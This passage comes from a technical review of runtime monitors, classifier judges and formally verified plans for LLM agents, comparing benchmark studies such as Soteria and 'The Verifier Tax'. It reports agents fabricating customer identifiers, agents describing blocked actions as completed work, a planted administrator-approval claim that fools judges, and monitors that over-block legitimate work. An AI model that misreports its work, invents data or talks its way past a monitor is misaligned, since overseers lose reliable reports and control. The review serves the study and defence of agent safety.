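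Gemma 2 9B, one of the judges Ray tested, blocked 78% of legitimate instructions when he calibrated it to miss at most 10% of malicious ones. When he lowered that limit to 5%, all 23 judges blocked everything.

This is partly due to a shortage of data. His method takes n known violations, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score in position k as the threshold, where

k = ⌊(n + 1) · target⌋

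and the brackets mean rounding down. He had 35 malicious instructions and used half of them for calibration, so n was 17 or 18. With a target of 10%, k is 1, so the single lowest-scoring malicious instruction sets the threshold. With a target of 5%, k is 0, and the method can meet the target only by blocking everything. It needs at least 19 known violations before it can do anything else.

The judges were also far from perfect. Depending on the judge, a random malicious instruction had a 66% to 86% chance of scoring higher than a random legitimate one. The judges saw only short instructions, without the conversation or the tool's output. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters wrongly blocked 3% of the legitimate calls at the 10% target, while one with 3 billion wrongly blocked 58%. An owner therefore cannot assume that a classifier's error rates on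 one kind of input will apply to another.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long run. If each violation has an independent chance β of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of H violations gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

If the monitor misses 10% of violations and the misses are independent, an agent that tries ten times gets at least one violation past it with probability 65%. Ray also gives a guarantee that does not need independence, which divides the permitted risk by the number of steps. To keep the risk over ten steps below 5%, the target for each step is 0.5%. By the formula for k, the monitor then needs at least 199 known violations before it can allow anything.

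False alarms accumulate too if the attribute is permanent. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports personal data in 2% of harmless documents, and one report taints the whole session. If the errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 harmless documents has a 64% chance of having its session tainted. Failing to detect real personal data has an equally lasting effect, because the session stays marked as clean and every later rule that relies on the taint uses the wrong value.

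A classifier also brings back a weakness that formal monitors are meant to avoid, because persuasive wording can change a language model's score. Ray tested 11 language-model judges by adding a short claim of administrator approval to the text they saw, without changing the underlying request. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate of eight of them by 20 to 60 percentage points. The designer can allow for such attacks by calibrating to a stricter target, but this requires a proven upper limit on how much an attacker can raise the miss rate, and testing a few phrases gives only a lower limit.

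### Rules that nobody wrote

Even with a perfect classifier and a perfect tracer, the rules might not cover everything that matters. For example, the payments model of Wu and colleagues does not record who receives the money, so a payment of 400 to a thief satisfies the same conditions as a payment of 400 to a supplier. The recipient would have to be added to the model before anyone could write a rule about it.

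Wu and colleagues concede this limit when they write that the verifier proves only "the absence of violations against explicitly defined axioms". Their guarantee assumes that people can list every dangerous transition in advance. The adversary in their threat model knows all the rules, so it can look for a missing one directly rather than by trial and error.

How much a list of rules leaves out depends on who wrote it and why. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) starts from a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Hong and colleagues had drafted the policy using GPT-5.2 and a hazard analysis, then coded 23 of the rules by hand. With those 23 enforced, the agent broke none of them in 300 runs.

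Mondl and colleagues had language models translate the whole policy into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, and added constraints from the software that served the records. When they replayed the same 300 runs, the larger set of rules would have blocked 167 (55.7%).

The 167 flagged runs were not necessarily harmful. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before it changes a record. The larger set blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record, so an agent that had to obey it could have updated almost nothing. But zero violations under the hand-coded rules is no more informative about safety, because the monitor never checked the other 65 rules.

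### Rules with the wrong meaning

Writing good rules takes a long time. Sistla and colleagues mention that the security community needed about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a system that restricts what programs on Linux may do. Having a language model translate a written policy into formal rules might save time, but a mistranslated rule can still pass the software's checks.

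Suppose the written policy requires approval for every deployment, but its translation into a formula only forbids deployment before the first approval. The formula is well formed, some runs satisfy it and others violate it, and a monitor can enforce it without error. However, once somebody has approved one version, the formula lets the agent deploy any other version without approval.

Dantas and colleagues identify specification as the main bottleneck in verifying agents. They report results on a benchmark from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well models translate English descriptions of planning problems into a formal language called PDDL. GPT-4o without examples got the meaning right in only 24.8% of translations, and the best model with extra training for the task did so in 34.2%. The problems involve tasks such as stacking blocks, so the figures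 are not direct evidence about safety rules.

Zuo and colleagues check a translation by turning it and the correct version into graphs of objects and their relations, adding any facts about the goal that the text leaves implicit, and testing whether the graphs have the same structure. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% described a problem that a planning program could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A test that only runs the planner would therefore have passed the roughly 70% that were solvable but wrong.

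The same pattern appears in more recent work on temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translation system whose formulas were well formed in 93.7% of cases, also satisfiable and non-trivial in 86.2%, but equivalent to the correct formula in only 27.8%. At least 58% of the formulas therefore passed every automatic check but had the wrong meaning. General-purpose models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 7% and 15% on the same test.

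Results vary widely with the test. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a model with 14 billion parameters got the meaning right in 68.5% of cases on its own and in 78.6% with symbolic checks. The general-purpose models in all these comparisons are either small or from 2024, so the percentages probably understate what the best current models can do.

A better model would make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones would be just as hard to detect automatically. The benchmarks can measure correctness because they contain a reference answer for every question, but someone formalising a new rule has none and has to read the formula or try it on runs whose correct verdict is already known. For the approval rule, a single run with one approval and two deployments would be enough.

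## What happens to the task when the monitor blocks an action

A safety proof does not show that an agent can finish its task, since a monitor that blocks every action also keeps a safe system safe. Baheri and Wei point out that their method can always certify a filter that permits only HALT, an action that hands control to a person. This filter has a certified risk of exactly zero, and they call it "safe and useless". Anyone choosing a monitor also needs to know how often the agent still finishes its task.

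### Counting safe completions

An ordinary success rate is not enough, because an agent can finish a task by breaking a rule. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, use a stricter measure, the safe success rate. For run i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the task ends correctly and 0 if not, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent breaks a rule at any point and 0 if not. Over n runs,

safe success rate = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ · (1 − Vᵢ)

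Suppose an agent finishes 60 runs out of 100 and breaks a rule in 25 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% and its safe success rate is 35%. If a monitor blocks the violation in all 25 runs and the agent finds a permitted way to finish 10 of them, the success rate falls to 45% and the safe success rate rises to 45%. If false alarms also stop 15 of the 35 runs that broke no rule, the safe success rate drops to 30%.

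A monitor can therefore raise or lower the rate, depending on its false alarms and on what the agent does after a refusal. Tether's false-alarm rate of 4.7% does not measure recovery, because the test replayed recorded commands and the agents could not react to a refusal.

### Many refusals, few safe completions

Sah and colleagues tested customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders through tools. They compared three agent designs on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, using two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They ran each combination of task, model and design three times, for 2,970 runs in total. In the simplest design, the model's tool calls took effect immediately. The other two added a planning step and a verifier that could reject a call and ask for a new one. In one of these, the verifier's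 prompt also contained the company's rules.

In the study's best-known result, the verifier stopped 94% of forbidden actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and domain. The 94% applies to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on retail tasks. Sah and colleagues define it as a share of proposed actions but elsewhere describe it as a share of runs. The table compares the simplest design with the one whose verifier had the rules.

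| Model and domain | Overall success, no verifier | Overall success, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The rates were at least as low without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rates. On airline tasks, GLM-4-9B safely completed 1 of 150 runs without the verifier and 7 with it.

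The main cause in retail was agents making up information. An agent is supposed to find the customer's account using details the customer provides. In one run without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to share any, so the agent searched for an invented "John Doe". The simulated shop accepted the search, and the benchmark scored the task as a success. Invented identifiers made up more than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures in retail. The verifier did little to stop them because its prompt told it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. The 94% therefore probably leaves out the most common violation.

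The verifier also differed greatly from the monitors in the earlier sections, because it was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt. If it refused three proposals in a row, the program carried out the last one anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, and counting those as failures would have changed the result of just one.

Sah and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover from a refusal, but the agents usually failed even without refusals or tool errors. In the two designs with a verifier, such runs succeeded 21.3% of the time, whether or not the agent broke a rule. Runs with refusals but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, and runs with both succeeded 7.7% of the time. The effect on computation is clearer, as planning and verification multiplied the number of tokens by between 2.0 and 2.8.

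Dantas and colleagues summarise the study as showing that enforcement reduces the safe success rate, which overstates its results. They give that claim the lowest of their four certainty ratings because it rests on a single study in a narrow domain and nobody has replicated the figures.

### Asking the agent again

Baheri and Wei found a very different pattern in their file-system sandbox. The agent's task was to make an authorised change in a production folder, and it had to get confirmation before writing. They tested seven controllers: a scripted agent and three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, with each size run at two levels of randomness. Each controller had 150 runs, 39 of which contained a planted instruction to do something destructive. When the filter refused a call, the program asked the model for another, and it ended the run safely on the fourth refusal in a row.

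None of the 1,050 runs behind the filter ended in harm. With 95% confidence, this puts each controller's true rate of harm at no more than 2%. Success varied much more, as the results for five of the controllers show:

| Controller | Harm, no filter | Harm, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, not random | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
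| 3 billion, not random | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, not random | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, random | 21.3% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter blocked the change and the program prompted the model again, it often went back for the confirmation it had skipped, which raised its success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. It could not have done so if the first blocked call had ended the run. The safety certificate would have been the same either way, because it covers only the calls that the program executes.

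The non-random 7-billion-parameter model caused harm only when a run contained a planted instruction. The filter blocked the resulting deletions, and the task success rate stayed at 55.3%. The non-random 1.5-billion-parameter model always began with the forbidden permission change and never finished the task, with or without the filter.

Recovery is easier in the sandbox than in most real work, because the sandbox has only five tools besides HALT and a model that keeps trying has few wrong moves available. But refusals can help in customer service too. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four fixed checks to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that was not repeated.

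Success rose because the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without an error message, and the benchmark scores the final state of the database. A forbidden cancellation therefore makes the run fail, and blocking it gives the agent another chance. For GPT-4o-mini, the checks added a net 31 successful runs out of 250, and 25 of those came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked an action. In those tasks, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In a small retail test, where the tools already reject forbidden changes, extra checks brought no gain.

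The checks did not always help. In one airline task, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. A check on baggage allowances was right in only 2 of its 42 refusals. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the explanation that accompanies each refusal.

The agent also needs to learn about a refusal promptly. In the procurement experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the state machine notified the agent of a refused action only on the next turn. With a 35-billion-parameter model, the agent therefore described 70 of 86 refused actions as finished work in its reply. When the notice arrived in the same turn, the agent described none of 89 refused actions that way.

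### Searching for a less restrictive monitor

A monitor disrupts the task less if it forbids only what it needs to. In the sandbox, the simple rule against anything seen fewer than ten times forbade 80.2% of state-action pairs, while Baheri and Wei's filter forbade only 4.2%.

The scripted agent succeeded 99% of the time under both filters because the logs came from a competent agent of the same kind and the filters permitted all its usual actions. The difference between the filters would matter for an agent that usually acts differently. For example, the simple rule would block a harmless extra read if the logged agent had rarely made one at that point.

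To find a filter that forbids little, Baheri and Wei use a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking further ahead:

1. Permit every action and calculate the worst-case risk from the start state.
2. If the risk is over budget, list the actions that the most dangerous controller would take.
3. For each of these, calculate how much the risk would fall if the filter forbade it. Divide the result by a cost, which is higher the more often a competent agent uses the action.
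4. Forbid an action that brings the risk within budget by itself, or otherwise the one with the highest ratio. Where possible, keep a route to the goal open. Then recalculate the risk and repeat from step 2.

Suppose that forbidding one action would lower the risk by 0.10 with a task penalty of 0.5, and forbidding another would lower it by 0.04 with a penalty of 0.01. The ratios of risk reduction to penalty are 0.2 and 4, so the search forbids the second action, which the task hardly needs.

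The weighting matters in their grid example, where the agent starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner, and the hazard is in the middle. Forbidding only the two moves out of the starting corner would make the agent perfectly safe, but it could never reach the goal. The weighted search instead forbids moves into the hazard and leaves a way around it.

The search always ends with a certified filter, because in the worst case it forbids everything except HALT. Baheri and Wei do not claim that it finds the least restrictive one. In the sandbox, they used a simpler version that forbids the riskiest remaining action first and keeps the goal reachable unless it has to forbid everything except HALT.

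Uncertainty in the logs also makes a filter stricter than necessary. On the grid, the filter forbade 50.5% of the pairs, although its true worst-case risk was 0.009 against a budget of 0.10. Using every logged observation, instead of a quota fixed in advance, would have reduced the share to 25.5%. But the certificate's validity depends on the quota, as well as on the assumption of abstract Markovness.

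### Soteria: a checked plan

Even a monitor with no false alarms can prevent an agent from finishing its task. In the office network from earlier, suppose the agent has to combine a public exchange rate with figures from the confidential database. It can finish if it looks up the rate first, but if it reads the database first, the taint keeps it off the public network and it cannot get the rate. The invariant holds in both cases. The monitor allows the database read and blocks only the later network request, when it is too late to change the order.

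*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan before it acts and checking the plan with Dafny, the language that Moon and Varshney used for their proofs. During Soteria's setup, a language model drafts two kinds of formal statement from the company's written policy and the tool definitions, and people correct them. Tool contracts state what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. Policy rules govern the order of calls and the data that passes between them. Setup took a few hours for each of three benchmarks.

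The plan is a guarded transition system, a state machine in which each step has a condition, called a guard, that must be true before the step can happen. Take a simplified airline policy that allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. A first plan might be:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
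3. If the result is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. If it is more than 24, refuse the request.

For each state s in the plan, Dafny makes three checks using a formula K(s) that describes all the information available to the plan at that point, such as the results of earlier calls.

- **Tool contracts.** If a call has guard g and precondition P, then K(s) ∧ g must imply P. This stops the plan from calling a tool with invalid inputs.
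- **Progress.** Some run must be able to reach each intermediate state, and K(s) must imply that at least one guard is true. The plan above passes, because every number is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the first guard were "less than 24", the plan would get stuck on a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.
- **Policy.** Dafny keeps a log of calls along each path. For every cancellation, the log must contain an earlier check, on the same reservation, that the customer has not flown. The plan has no such check, so Dafny rejects it.

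Soteria sends the error back to the language model, which repairs the plan and tries again, up to eight times. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the best one and warns the agent about the rules it could not verify.

While the agent works, Soteria shows it the remaining part of the plan. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears. A separate monitor checks each proposed call against the contracts and policy rules, using the record of earlier calls. If the agent tries to cancel without checking whether any flights have been flown, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing step, and the plan shows how to continue. The agent may depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule, so it can look up another reservation if the customer asks. A stricter mode permits only the steps in the plan.

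The plan can also require steps that a monitor cannot enforce by blocking actions. One benchmark requires the agent to read each file back after writing it. Dafny can prove that every path to a successful end includes this step. At run time, Soteria can only check at the end whether the agent did it.

The progress check does not guarantee that the agent will finish the task. It relies on accurate tool contracts, and the plan cannot contain loops. "Refuse the request" also counts as an end state, so a plan that refused every request could pass all three checks unless its own contract ruled that out.

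### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and a terminal. They compared it with an agent with no guardrail and with three existing guardrail systems. The table gives the safe success rate for the best of these four alternatives, followed by the rate for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
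|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations in any of these runs, which is expected because the monitor enforced the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations. They also corrected some of the rules while auditing the results.

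The gains in completion are more informative, but they vary in size and cause. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts at a plan instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, the best alternative, 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Much of the large retail gain for Claude Opus 4.6 had little to do with blocking. Without a plan, the model often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human, whereas the plan included an instruction to make the change.

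Soteria still reduced task completion on Toolathlon. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks but broke a rule in most of those. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. Haiku's overall completion rate fell from 16.3% to 9.3%.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With an unchecked plan, GPT-5.4-mini had a safe success rate of 44% and Gemini 3 Flash 32%. Adding Dafny's checks brought these rates to 46% and 32%, and adding reusable sub-plans for standard procedures raised them to 50% and 38%. Adding the monitor then raised them to 60% and 62%. Gemini's overall completion rate was 62% both before and after this last step, so the monitor replaced violations with compliant completions without lowering the total. He and colleagues did not test the monitor with an unchecked plan, so it is unclear how much the proof adds once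 the agent has both a plan and a monitor.

### Why the studies differ

The effect of blocking an action depends heavily on the type of task. On the airline tasks, breaking a rule often ruins the result, so a correct refusal can only help. Zhang and colleagues also found that a monitor built from the airline's policy raised a 235-billion-parameter model's success rate from 39% to 54%, though it made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely attempted forbidden changes. In Sah and colleagues' retail tasks, by contrast, an agent could invent a customer's details and still produce the right final database, so blocking the violation would have made the task fail unless the agent found another way to complete it.

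A monitor can also lower task success if it has to judge something that its state does not determine. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PM-Bench, where the agent must recognise from free text when a planned action is due. When the monitor enforced a language model's judgement of whether an action was due, the 35-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.63 to 0.55. The monitor blocked about 22 selections in each run, of which 17 were actually due.

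Being allowed to retry explains part of the gap, but Sah and colleagues' agents could retry as well. A retry helps when the agent can work out a permitted next step, which is easier with five tools than in a conversation with a reluctant customer. Sah and colleagues also used small models, and stronger ones may recover better.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that guidance helps. It compared blocking alone with blocking plus trusted guidance on finding another route. In 864 runs, agents lost a required protection 97 times without enforcement and never with it. When a service failed, adding guidance raised the rate at which one model completed the task with proper protection by 22.2 percentage points, but the benefit varied between models.

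Sometimes the agent has no permitted way to complete the task, and Ma and colleagues then count stopping as the correct outcome. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer wanted a refund for a ticket and insisted they had booked it ten hours earlier, but the database showed the booking was more than a day old. The verifier blocked the refund. The agent explained the policy, transferred the customer to a human, and received full marks on the benchmark.
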